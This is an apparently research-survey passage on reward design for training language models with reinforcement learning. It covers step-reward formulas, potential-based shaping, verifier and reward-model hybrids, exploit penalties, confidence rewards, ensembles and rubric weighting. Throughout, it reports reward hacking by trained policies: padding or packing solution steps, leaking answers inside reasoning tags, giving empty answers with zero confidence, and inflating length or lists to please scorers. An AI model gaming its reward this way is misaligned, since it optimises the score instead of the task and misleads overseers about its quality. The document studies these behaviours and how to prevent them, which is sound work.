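Here k of the n steps are correct according to the grader, and y is the overall verdict, 0 or 1. A failed solution with four correct steps out of five earns 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. If the policy splits those four steps into 19 and keeps the same mistake, it earns 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38. In a group where every solution fails, that difference is enough to give the longer solution a positive advantage. The policy did start splitting its work into more steps. It used 19 steps on one problem at training step 80 and 39 by training step 270, spreading simple additions over several steps. This formula gave the lowest accuracy of those tested.

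A formula from earlier work caused the opposite problem. It gives each step a reward of +1/K if correct and −1/K if wrong, where K is the number of steps in the solution, and compares that reward with the average over all steps in the group. Suppose a group has three five-step solutions and one single-step solution, all without mistakes. Each step in the longer solutions earns 0.2, and the single step earns 1. The average over the 16 steps is 0.25, so each step of the longer solutions gets an advantage of about −0.26, while the single step gets +3.87. The policy learned to pack its whole solution into one step. The verdict had four times the weight of this component, but it is the same for all four solutions because they all pass.

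Rahman and colleagues also tried a rule that cancels the update for correct steps in failed solutions and for wrong steps in successful ones. Without a penalty for extra steps, the solutions again grew longer, and the grader found few errors in the long ones, so the rule had few errors to act on. In the main comparison of formulas, this approach had the highest average accuracy on three benchmarks, 44.0%, against 41.13% for only the verdict and the format check.

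The verdict alone was still a strong reward. On six benchmarks, it produced an average accuracy of 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for a verifier with access to the right answers. A grader trained to give only a verdict, without checking steps first, did much worse (33.53% on the three benchmarks), so the policy could benefit from step-by-step checking even though it received only a yes or no.

Summing step scores is part of the problem, because extra easy steps can raise the total. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes work by Cheng and colleagues, who replaced the usual sum of future step rewards with their minimum, which extra steps can't raise, and saw much less gaming.

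### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Researchers training simulated robots had met this problem decades earlier. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist that earned a reward for progress towards a goal learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. They give each state s of the task a number Φ(s), its potential, which might measure closeness to the goal. The added reward for moving from s to s′ is then

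F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. It is usually 1 for language models, meaning no discount. In that case the cyclist gains potential while approaching the goal and loses the same amount while riding away, so a full circle earns nothing.

The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. With γ = 1 and states s₀ to s_T, the added rewards sum to

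[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of the final state has to be zero because, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, no later move subtracts it. The added rewards then total −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best even if the potential is a poor guide. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task.

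For a language model, the starting state is the prompt and each token is an action. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes training a model to predict the remaining length of a response and using that prediction as the potential. This gives the policy feedback at every token without directly rewarding short answers.

A score for a finished response is different. Treat the whole response as a single move from the prompt to the end of the episode. The final potential is zero, so

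F = γ × 0 − Φ(prompt) = −Φ(prompt)

This is the same for every response to the prompt, so GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group's average. A bonus that meets the safety condition therefore can't distinguish one failed attempt from another. Any grade that does distinguish between finished responses falls outside the guarantee and can change which policy is best.

Even a small bonus can lead training to favour a less accurate policy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and clear working adds up to 0.1. Every correct response still outscores every wrong one, but training favours a higher average reward, which a policy can sometimes reach by giving up some accuracy for the bonus. A policy that is right half the time and never earns the bonus averages 0.50, while one that is right 42% of the time and always earns the full bonus averages 0.52.

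Designers increasingly ask language models to write these intermediate rewards. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that bonuses given at every step can favour longer episodes, much as the step ratio did in mathematics, and that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which behaviour scores best. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) advises designers to use the potential form or explain why they need something more general.

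### Pass-or-fail, graded and blended rewards compared

Few experiments compare these kinds of reward directly. Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, trained Qwen3-4B on grade-school mathematics problems with four rewards. The "hard" reward gave 1 for a correct answer, plus a small bonus for the right format. The continuous reward combined scores for the answer's closeness to the right number, the text's predictability to the model, signs of reasoning such as length and mathematical symbols, and consistency. Two hybrids shifted gradually between these rewards, one starting with the hard reward and the other with the continuous one.

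| Reward | Final accuracy | Average training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40% | 0.287 |
| Continuous | 28% | 0.589 |
| Hybrid, continuous to hard | 33% | 0.588 |
| Hybrid, hard to continuous | 33% | 0.589 |

The rewards use different scales, so the last column can't be used to rank the methods, but it shows that a policy can easily earn a fairly high continuous reward while getting most answers wrong. Part of that reward came from near misses. If the right answer is 42, a wrong answer of 41 still gets e^(−1/42), or about 0.98, on the main term for closeness.

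This is weak evidence against grading itself. Sahoo used one random seed, 200 training steps and 100 test problems. Treated as independent samples, the 40% and 28% differ by about 1.8 standard errors. The continuous reward also added several criteria at once, some of them very crude, so the lower accuracy may come from those criteria rather than the finer scale. The hybrids reached their peak accuracy only one step sooner than the hard reward, and one of them had the lowest stability score of the four, although Sahoo credits them in the abstract with faster and more stable training.

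A larger comparison, in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), favours carefully combining a verifier with a learned reward model for mathematics. In its method, HERO, the verifier first sorts the responses to a prompt into passes and failures. HERO then rescales the reward model's scores within each set, so that failures lie between −α and α and passes between 1 − β and 1 + β. With α and β both set to 0.05, the worst pass receives 0.95 and the best failure 0.05, so no reward-model score can lift a failure above a pass.

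They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers and tested it on four benchmarks of such problems and two whose answers are hard to check by rule.

| Reward | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Verifier only | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |

A weighted blend of the two signals did not produce this gain. With equal weights, it scored 58.7 on the easy benchmarks and 61.4 on one of the hard ones, almost the same as the verifier alone (58.3 and 61.0). HERO scored 73.2 on that hard benchmark. Replacing the reward model with one ten times larger made little difference, so how the signals are combined seems to matter more than the quality of the scores.

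Most of the benefit came from grading the failures. In a separate test, grading only the failures raised accuracy on the hard benchmark from 62.2% to 68.4%, while grading only the passes raised it to 65.2%. Some of those failures were probably correct answers that the verifier had rejected. On a set of hard-to-check problems, the most reliable of the rule-based verifiers accepted none of the wrong answers but only 68.4% of the right ones. At a lenient threshold, the reward model accepted 91.7% of the right answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

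Training against the reward model alone failed when the problems were hard to verify. The average score the reward model gave rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at around 75% and then fell below 20%. By step 150, accuracy was effectively zero. On problems that were easy to check, training against the same reward model remained stable, with accuracy around 80%.

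Tao and colleagues tested HERO only in mathematics, where good verifiers exist, although it also beat both single rewards on average with a second base model. The narrow limits on its reward model scores protect less than they appear to. In a group of failures, HERO stretches these scores to fill the range from −0.05 to 0.05, even if they were almost identical. Under standard GRPO, the narrowness of that range then has no effect. The verifier keeps failures below passes, but when a group has no passes, the reward model's scores alone determine which failures training reinforces.

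## What adding more criteria can fix

The simplest reason to add a criterion is to reward something the old reward ignored. In the small experiment with answer tags, a weighted sum of accuracy and format improved both, while rewarding either one alone damaged the other. Combining scores can also cancel some of their errors, and a list of specific checks can replace a vague overall grade.

### Penalties for known exploits

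Once developers have seen how a policy games a reward, they can charge for it. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried this on medical exam questions with four options. Their prompt asked for reasoning between one pair of tags and the chosen option between another. In earlier work, policies rewarded only for correct answers had found two ways around such instructions. Some stated the answer between the reasoning tags without doing any reasoning, and others wrote their reasoning outside the tags. Bin Tarek and Beheshti kept the reward for correctness and subtracted a penalty for each exploit:

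R = 1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × P_answer − 0.3 × P_structure

Correctness is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 if both are wrong. P_answer penalizes text between the reasoning tags that resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". A small network turns the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which is then compared with the phrases. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, the penalty equals that similarity. P_structure is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the reasoning tags.

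The researchers trained two models with 3 billion parameters on 1,000 exam questions, with and without the penalties. They then tested the models on 200 questions from the same exam and 200 from another health benchmark.

| Model and test | Accuracy without penalties | Accuracy with penalties | Violations without penalties | Violations with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same exam | 34% | 40% | 23% | 5% |
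| Qwen, other benchmark | 19% | 19% | 45% | 20% |
| Llama, same exam | 41% | 42% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama, other benchmark | 20% | 15% | 32% | 36% |

The penalties clearly reduced Qwen's violations. Llama's changes are small enough to be due to chance on a 200-question exam. Before fine-tuning, Llama broke the rules on only 3% of the exam questions, so the training seems to have introduced some of the violations that the penalties then removed.

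The violation rate is also a lenient measure, because Bin Tarek and Beheshti calculated it with the same similarity test and word limit that set the penalties. A policy that had learned to leak the answer in different words, or to stop just short of the word limit, would be counted as complying. They also asked 15 people to compare responses, and report that the penalised Llama model won more than five times as often as the original Llama. But the original had received no fine-tuning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties. The reported statistics are also inconsistent, because a five-to-one preference in 150 ratings spread over four options implies a chi-square value of at least 27, and they report 13.36.

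A penalty works only if it costs the policy more than the exploit earns. Suppose an exploit raises the average reward by g, and a detector flags a share d of the responses that use it and a share f of the honest ones. With a penalty of w, the exploit stops paying when

w(d − f) > g

Suppose an exploit gains g = 0.3 in reward from the other criteria, and the detector's penalty has weight w = 0.5. A detector that catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 10% of honest responses is good enough, because it penalizes exploits by an average of 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4 more than honest responses, which exceeds g. A detector that catches only 60% of exploits, with the same false alarm rate, is not good enough, because the difference is only 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.25. Developers can compensate for a weak detector by raising w, but this also increases the penalty for false alarms, and the policy then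 learns to avoid whatever triggers them.

*Steering RL Training* compares two uses of such a detector: penalising the flagged responses and leaving them out of the update. With a perfectly accurate detector, both curbed the gaming, and the resulting policies performed at least as well as one trained where cheating was impossible. Developers rarely have a detector that accurate, and if they did, they could usually build it into the original reward.

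### Paying for honest confidence

Pass-or-fail rewards also encourage guessing, and for this hole there is a repair with a mathematical proof behind it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence q, between 0 and 1, after each answer. Write c = 1 if the answer is correct and c = 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast quality. At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer loses 0.01.

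If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is never negative, so the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the real chance of being right. The average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the policy also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. For example, if an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model earns 0.36 on average by stating 60% and 0.20 by claiming certainty. If the chance is 30%, it earns 0.09 on average by stating 30% and −0.40 by claiming certainty.

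Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where the answer depends on facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the key paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. They also tested the models on six datasets not used in training.

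| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the confidence term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point and almost eliminated the calibration error there. After training on correctness alone, the model had claimed at least 90% confidence in nearly every HotpotQA answer. In a separate run on mathematics, the two rewards gave accuracies of 72.7% and 72.9%, and the confidence term reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Calibration also improved on the six other datasets, but the error there remained large. On unfamiliar questions, the model still sometimes assigned high confidence to several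 contradictory answers.

Simpler remedies reduced the error less. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34. A reward of 0.5 for saying "I don't know" left the error at 0.31, because the model learns from it only whether its confidence is above or below 50%. A second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict which answers were right came close to matching the confidence reward, with errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere, but it requires running two large models. The confidence reward also worked on OLMo-2-7B, where the error was 0.09 compared with 0.38 for correctness alone, and less well on the newer Qwen3-8B, where it was 0.23 compared with 0.36.

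The proof depends on the weights. If correctness has a weight of v instead of 1, an honest answer earns an average of p² − (1 − v)p. With v = 0.5, this is negative whenever p is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns exactly 0, so it scores higher than an honest attempt on hard questions. With v = 0, it scores higher than any honest attempt unless p is 1. Damani and colleagues trained a policy on the confidence term alone, and it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy.

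The shape of the penalty also matters. A logarithmic penalty rewards honest confidence too, but it grows without limit as the confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. With equal weights, deliberate failure earns more reward than an honest answer whenever p, the probability of being correct, is below about 0.65. Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task, predicting the next draw from an unknown distribution over five options. The policy trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, while the one trained with the squared penalty reached 34.4% accuracy. As with the flawed verifiers, however, a policy does not always find an available loophole. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version did not collapse and reached 59.5% accuracy.

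### Averaging out scoring errors

Developers can also add scores without having any particular exploit in mind. If several scorers make different mistakes, some of the mistakes cancel in the average. Suppose K scorers rate the same response, each scorer's error has variance s², and any two errors have correlation c. The error of the average then has variance

(1/K²) × [K s² + K(K − 1) c s²] = s²(c + (1 − c)/K)

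The first term in the square brackets comes from each scorer's own variance, and the second comes from the covariance between every pair. With ten scorers and no correlation, the variance falls to 0.10 s². With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 0.55 s², and adding more scorers cannot bring it below 0.50 s². After the first ten, adding a scorer that makes different mistakes reduces the variance far more than adding another of the same kind.

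The formula also applies to errors in marking a rubric, since mistakes on separate items partly cancel in the total. But the same judge usually marks every item, so its errors may be highly correlated. A judge biased toward confident prose, for example, may be too lenient on all twenty items.

Training makes the shared errors more important than the formula suggests, because the policy shifts toward responses that score well. Suppose one scorer in ten overrates bullet points by 0.5, and all ten overrate long replies by 0.5. After averaging, bullet points raise the reward by 0.05 and length still raises it by 0.5, so the policy will mostly learn to write longer replies. Under GRPO, even the 0.05 can produce a large advantage if the responses in a group would otherwise score the same.

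Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They study best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without any training. As n grows, it becomes more likely that the chosen response won because its score was an overestimate. Under some assumptions about the scores, they prove that the true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once, as in the familiar rise and fall.

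### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores are merged into one. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles in Gao and colleagues' setup, where a large "gold" reward model replaces human judges. They trained five small reward models on the same data from different random seeds. In some runs they reversed 25% of the preference labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

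They compared three ways of merging the five scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose the models give one response 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and all give another 0.38. The first response has the higher mean, 0.40 to 0.38, because one model gave it 0.9. The second has the higher minimum, 0.38 to 0.20, and also scores higher under the third rule with a multiplier of 0.5, by 0.38 to 0.368.

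With best-of-n sampling, all three rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The gold score did not decline under the minimum or the variance rule, even with 12,500 responses to choose from, but it declined under the plain mean when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance rule reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty, with a multiplier of 0.01, to prevent it. A single reward model needed a multiplier of 0.2, which made the policy perform noticeably worse.

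Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when the reward models were used for optimisation, by picking the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and chatbot replies.

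The source of the variety therefore mattered. One kind of ensemble combined reward models that were pretrained separately, and another combined models that shared their pretraining. On a summarisation task with best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen by the first kind beat the original policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the second kind and 85.3% for a single reward model. Taking the plain mean of the models' scores usually worked as well as more cautious ways of combining them.

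A larger reward model trained on the same data determined those wins, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. The researchers therefore used a separate language model, PaLM 2, as a second judge. PaLM 2 also preferred the ensembles, but its judgments revealed more gaming in the reinforcement learning runs than the first judge's had.

Some of that gaming was easy to see. Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers written as lists from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members. Summaries optimised for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Summaries optimised for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which avoided the risk of getting them wrong. Every member of the ensemble gave high scores to these habits, so averaging the scores could not remove the incentive.

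Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members of a reward model ensemble make the same mistakes on text far from their training data. They warn that Monte Carlo dropout may have the same weakness. Viswanathan and colleagues later used dropout to decide which reward scores really differ, so their clusters could miss a mistake that the reward model makes no matter which units are dropped.

Training and running an ensemble of reward models takes more computing power than using one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) gave one reward model three output layers and found that it worked about as well as three full models. WARM, another 2024 method, averages the weights of several reward models into a single network. Both methods save computing power by relying on shared pretraining, so they lose the variety that helped most in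 the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains these results mathematically. It analyses a policy perfectly optimised against the average of n reward models, with a KL penalty. As n grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all the reward models the same process could produce, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the models' errors have no shared direction, this limit is as good as training on the true reward. If the models share a bias, adding more of them makes the policy follow that bias more reliably.

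Optimisation can strongly magnify an error in the reward. In the perfectly optimised policy, overrating a response by δ multiplies its probability, relative to an equally good response, by e^(δ/λ), where λ is the multiplier on the KL penalty. At the 0.04 that *DeepSeekMath* used, an error of 0.2 makes the overrated response about 148 times as likely as the other. Halving the error to 0.1 reduces that factor to about 12, so even partial cancellation can help considerably. However, the researchers did not test ensembles, and PPO and GRPO fell well short of the theoretical optimum in their experiments, so real training may follow these formulas only loosely.

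### Named checks in place of one grade

Reward models and judges often give a single grade for overall quality, so nobody can tell what earned it. If someone asks a chatbot about chest pain, a longer, warmer reply may get a better grade without containing better advice. A rubric could instead include an item for whether the reply tells the person to call an ambulance if the pain spreads to an arm. Warmth and length do not satisfy that item if the judge applies it correctly. The lists that came to dominate the helpfulness experiment would not directly earn anything either, unless the rubric included an item that rewarded lists.

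In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) argue that splitting a reward into separate criteria lets developers trace a low score to the criterion that caused it and choose which aspects of a response to reward. Errors are also easier to fix. If people disagree with the judge on one criterion, developers can reword it without retraining a reward model.

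Named checks can also set an absolute standard. The comparisons that train most reward models record which response is better but not by how much. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of a response that refuses a harmful request and then provides the instructions anyway. It might well beat a response that provides them without refusing, although both are unsafe. A check for the harmful instructions would fail both.

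Methods differ in how they use the list. *Rubrics as Rewards* either adds up the weighted items or has the judge read the whole list and give one score, and then trains with GRPO. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) writes a checklist for each instruction and adds up the weighted results. It uses the totals to pair better responses with worse ones, and trains on these pairs with DPO, which learns directly from comparisons.

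The case for named checks depends on narrow questions being easier to judge than broad ones, which isn't guaranteed. In the medical experiment, Bin Tarek and Beheshti had two language models, GPT-4o and MedGemma, rate the same responses to 50 questions. For the model trained without penalties, the correlation between the two judges' scores was 0.62 for accuracy, −0.19 for following the format, and −0.11 for the quality of the reasoning. For the model trained with penalties, it was 0.31 for accuracy and close to zero for the other two. Fifty questions is a small sample, and correlations can be low simply because nearly all responses pass. Still, the judges did not agree on "follows the required format", even though it is about as specific as a criterion can be.

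How an item is written also affects its score. Shan and Shao note that yes-or-no items are easy to add up but coarse, while written descriptions of several quality levels allow finer distinctions. They add that a judge's scores can change with the wording and layout of the criteria. A policy can learn to exploit these weaknesses, so a rubric that works well for grading finished responses may work less well as a reward.

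### When these fixes work

These fixes all depend on accurate checks, even the confidence reward, which has a proof. That reward trains a model to predict whether the checker will accept its answer. If the checker rejects 10% of correct answers, as mathematical checkers often do, a model that is always right earns the most reward by stating 90% confidence.

The scorers must also make different errors. This applies to penalties as much as to ensembles, because a detector that misses the same cheating as the main verifier adds no protection. Before training, developers can have people grade a sample of the starting policy's responses and check whether the scorers fail on the same ones. They need to repeat this test during training, as they would with a single verifier.

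Finally, designers have to know about an exploit before they can write a penalty for it. Bin Tarek and Beheshti could write their two penalties because earlier researchers had published the exploits. Penalising one exploit can also push the policy towards another, which *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes as redirected optimisation pressure. A length penalty, for instance, doesn't stop a policy from flattering the reader.

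## What a weighted sum leaves open to exploitation

Adding criteria to a reward helps only if the rule that combines them ranks responses sensibly. A weighted sum can rank a bad response above a good one even when every score is correct. This flaw is in the ranking, so it exists before training starts and doesn't depend on the training method.

### Trading away the criterion that matters most

In the chest pain example, suppose a rubric gives a weight of 3 to one vital criterion, telling the person to call an ambulance if the pain spreads to an arm. Nine minor criteria, such as a kind tone and short paragraphs, have a weight of 1 each, so the weights add up to 12.

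| Response | Ambulance advice | Minor criteria met | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 9 of 9 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| B | Yes | 5 of 9 | 8/12 = 0.67 |

Response A could lead to someone's death, yet it gets the higher reward. This is called compensation, where success on some criteria makes up for failure on another. With these weights, any four minor criteria together outweigh the vital one.

Spot checks may not reveal the problem. If responses meet each minor criterion half the time, independently, a random response that omits the ambulance advice outscores a random response that includes it only about 5% of the time. But a response that omits the advice and meets all nine minor criteria outscores about 75% of the responses that include it.

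To stop this, the vital criterion needs a weight above 9, the total weight of the minor ones. With a weight of 10, a response that gives only the ambulance advice earns 10/19, or 0.53, and a response that meets every minor criterion but omits that advice earns 0.47. But the higher weight weakens the signal about everything else, because each minor criterion now makes up 5.3% of the reward instead of 8.3%. A judge's mistake on the vital criterion also shifts the reward by 0.53 instead of 0.25.

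The required weight grows with the number of minor criteria. With nineteen of them, it must be at least 20. A designer who adds three overlapping items about politeness has in effect given politeness a weight of 3. If the designer wants a strict order of importance among ten yes-or-no criteria, each weight has to exceed the sum of all the weights below it. The smallest whole numbers that work are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, which makes the least important criterion worth less than 0.1% of the maximum reward.

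Even these weights protect the vital criterion only in comparisons between single responses. A policy's reward is averaged over many responses, so it can still trade one criterion for another, as it could with the small bonus for clear working. With a vital weight of 10, a policy that always gives the ambulance advice and meets none of the minor criteria averages 10/19. A policy that always meets the nine minor criteria and gives the advice only 20% of the time averages 11/19. With a vital weight of w, the second policy averages more than the first whenever it omits the advice in a share of responses below 9/w. That limit is 90% when w is 10 and still 1% when w is 900.

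However, weights don't always have to be exact, as Skalse and colleagues show with their cleaning robot example. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a proxy that counts every room as 1 never ranks a worse set of cleaned rooms above a better one. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen (2 to 1), even though the owner values the clean kitchen more (3 to 2.5).

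### Extremes that beat a balanced response

Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation that is both complete and easy to follow, and the policy can produce three kinds of response. The first is complete but impossible to follow, and scores (1, 0). The second is clear but leaves out nearly everything, and scores (0, 1). The third does moderately well on both, and scores (0.45, 0.45). If completeness has weight w and clarity has weight 1 − w, the rewards are as follows.

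| Scores | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| (0, 1) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The balanced response never scores highest, because one of the two weights is always at least 0.5 and so one of the extremes always earns at least 0.5. A developer who sees responses that are complete but unreadable may raise the weight on clarity, and the highest-scoring response will then switch directly to the other extreme.

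This is a well-known result in multi-objective optimisation, the study of decisions with several goals. The balanced response is on the Pareto front, the set of options for which any alternative that does better on one goal does worse on another. But Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, point out that some options lie in concave parts of the front, where no set of linear weights gives them the highest reward. On a graph of the two scores, all points with the same weighted reward lie on a straight line, and moving that line outward increases the reward. The point (0.45, 0.45) lies inside the straight line between the two extremes, so at least one extreme always has a higher reward. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe linear weighting as standard practice, citing a 2013 survey of multi-objective decision-making by Roijers, Vamplew, Whiteson and Dazeley.

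Whether the weighted sum is wrong here depends on what the developers want. A policy that produces each extreme half the time averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better than (0.45, 0.45) on both criteria. If only the averages matter, that policy is better. But each reader sees only one response, and the averages don't show that every response from this policy is either an unreadable explanation or an empty one.

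Using the lower of the two scores as the reward, instead of a weighted sum, favours the balanced response, which earns 0.45 while each extreme earns 0. The lower score has to be taken for each response before any averaging. If the scores are averaged first, the mixture of the two extremes again earns more than the balanced response, 0.5 to 0.45.

This example bears on a wider dispute about whether a single number can express what people want. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They argue that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk, and that methods designed for several objectives solve only special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with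 one entry. They add that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change. They also argue that a single number can't represent some preferences, such as a lexicographic ordering, in which any gain on the first criterion, however small, outweighs any gain on the second.

The three explanations support Vamplew and colleagues' objection to weighted sums, but not to single-number rewards in general, because the lower of two scores is also a single number. Their point about lexicographic orderings is stronger, but it depends on what the criteria measure. Weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 reproduce the lexicographic order exactly when one response is judged on ten yes-or-no criteria. No weights can reproduce it when the criteria are instead the rates at which a policy meets each of those ten, because a rate can take any value from 0 to 1.

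Silver and colleagues are also asking a somewhat different question, which is what abilities would emerge from maximising some reward in a rich environment. They suggest that many different rewards would lead to similar abilities. Even if that is true, a developer who needs every reply about chest pain to include advice about calling an ambulance still has to find a reward that produces this behaviour.

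### What happens to qualities without a score

A quality that has no criterion effectively has a weight of zero. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied the consequences for human workers, asking how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. In their example, teachers paid by their students' test scores may spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who passed test answers to students to get a better performance rating.

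In their model, a worker divides effort among tasks and bears a personal cost that depends on all of those efforts. Suppose the employer measures task 1 perfectly and cannot measure task 2. If the worker does some of both, the best bonus for each unit of task 1 is

α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on task 1 and task 2. C₂₂ is how much harder further effort on task 2 becomes for the worker with each unit of effort on task 2, and C₁₂ is how much harder it becomes with each unit of effort on task 1. C₁₂/C₂₂ is therefore the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces.

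The damage from an incomplete measure depends on whether measured and unmeasured work compete. If both tasks are worth 1 and don't affect each other, the best bonus for the measured task is 1. The best bonus falls to 0.5 if each unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, and to zero if it displaces a full unit. It rises to 1.5 if each unit of measured work brings half a unit of unmeasured work with it. Noise in the measurement reduces the best bonus if the worker dislikes risk.

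Holmstrom and Milgrom model a home renovation in which the homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. They assume that the contractor's cost depends only on total effort and that the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus. Under these assumptions, they prove that the best linear contract pays a fixed wage, because any bonus for speed would draw all the effort away from the details.

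The nearest equivalent for a language model is a constant reward, under which the model keeps whatever good habits it learned by imitating people but doesn't improve. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the other tasks to someone else, so that strong incentives for the first worker don't harm the other tasks.

### How far the damage can go

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when optimising an incomplete list of goals makes things worse than at the start. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources make it impossible to raise all of them indefinitely. A machine maximises a proxy that includes only J of these attributes, where J < L.

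They first prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the machine could increase its score by slightly lowering a missing attribute and using the freed resources to raise one that the proxy counts. In their example, the proxy for a content recommendation system counts advertising revenue and the quality of engagement but leaves out diversity and the well-being of the community. The true value rises at first, levels off and then falls, and the same happens whichever two attributes the proxy counts.

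Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can become as large as one likes:

- For any level of true value u, the states that satisfy the resource limit and are worth at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough.

Diminishing returns can satisfy the compactness condition. For example, the condition holds if each attribute contributes separately to total value and total resource use, the resources needed to raise an attribute never become negligible, and the value gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero.

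The result depends heavily on the second condition, as an example from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows. Let the true value be x + y, where neither x nor y can go below zero and limited resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. A machine that maximises x alone ends at about (4.25, 0), for a true value of 4.25. That is a loss if it started from (3, 3), where the true value was 6, but a small gain if it started from (2, 2), where it was 4. The compactness condition holds in both cases, but y can't fall low enough to cause a disaster.

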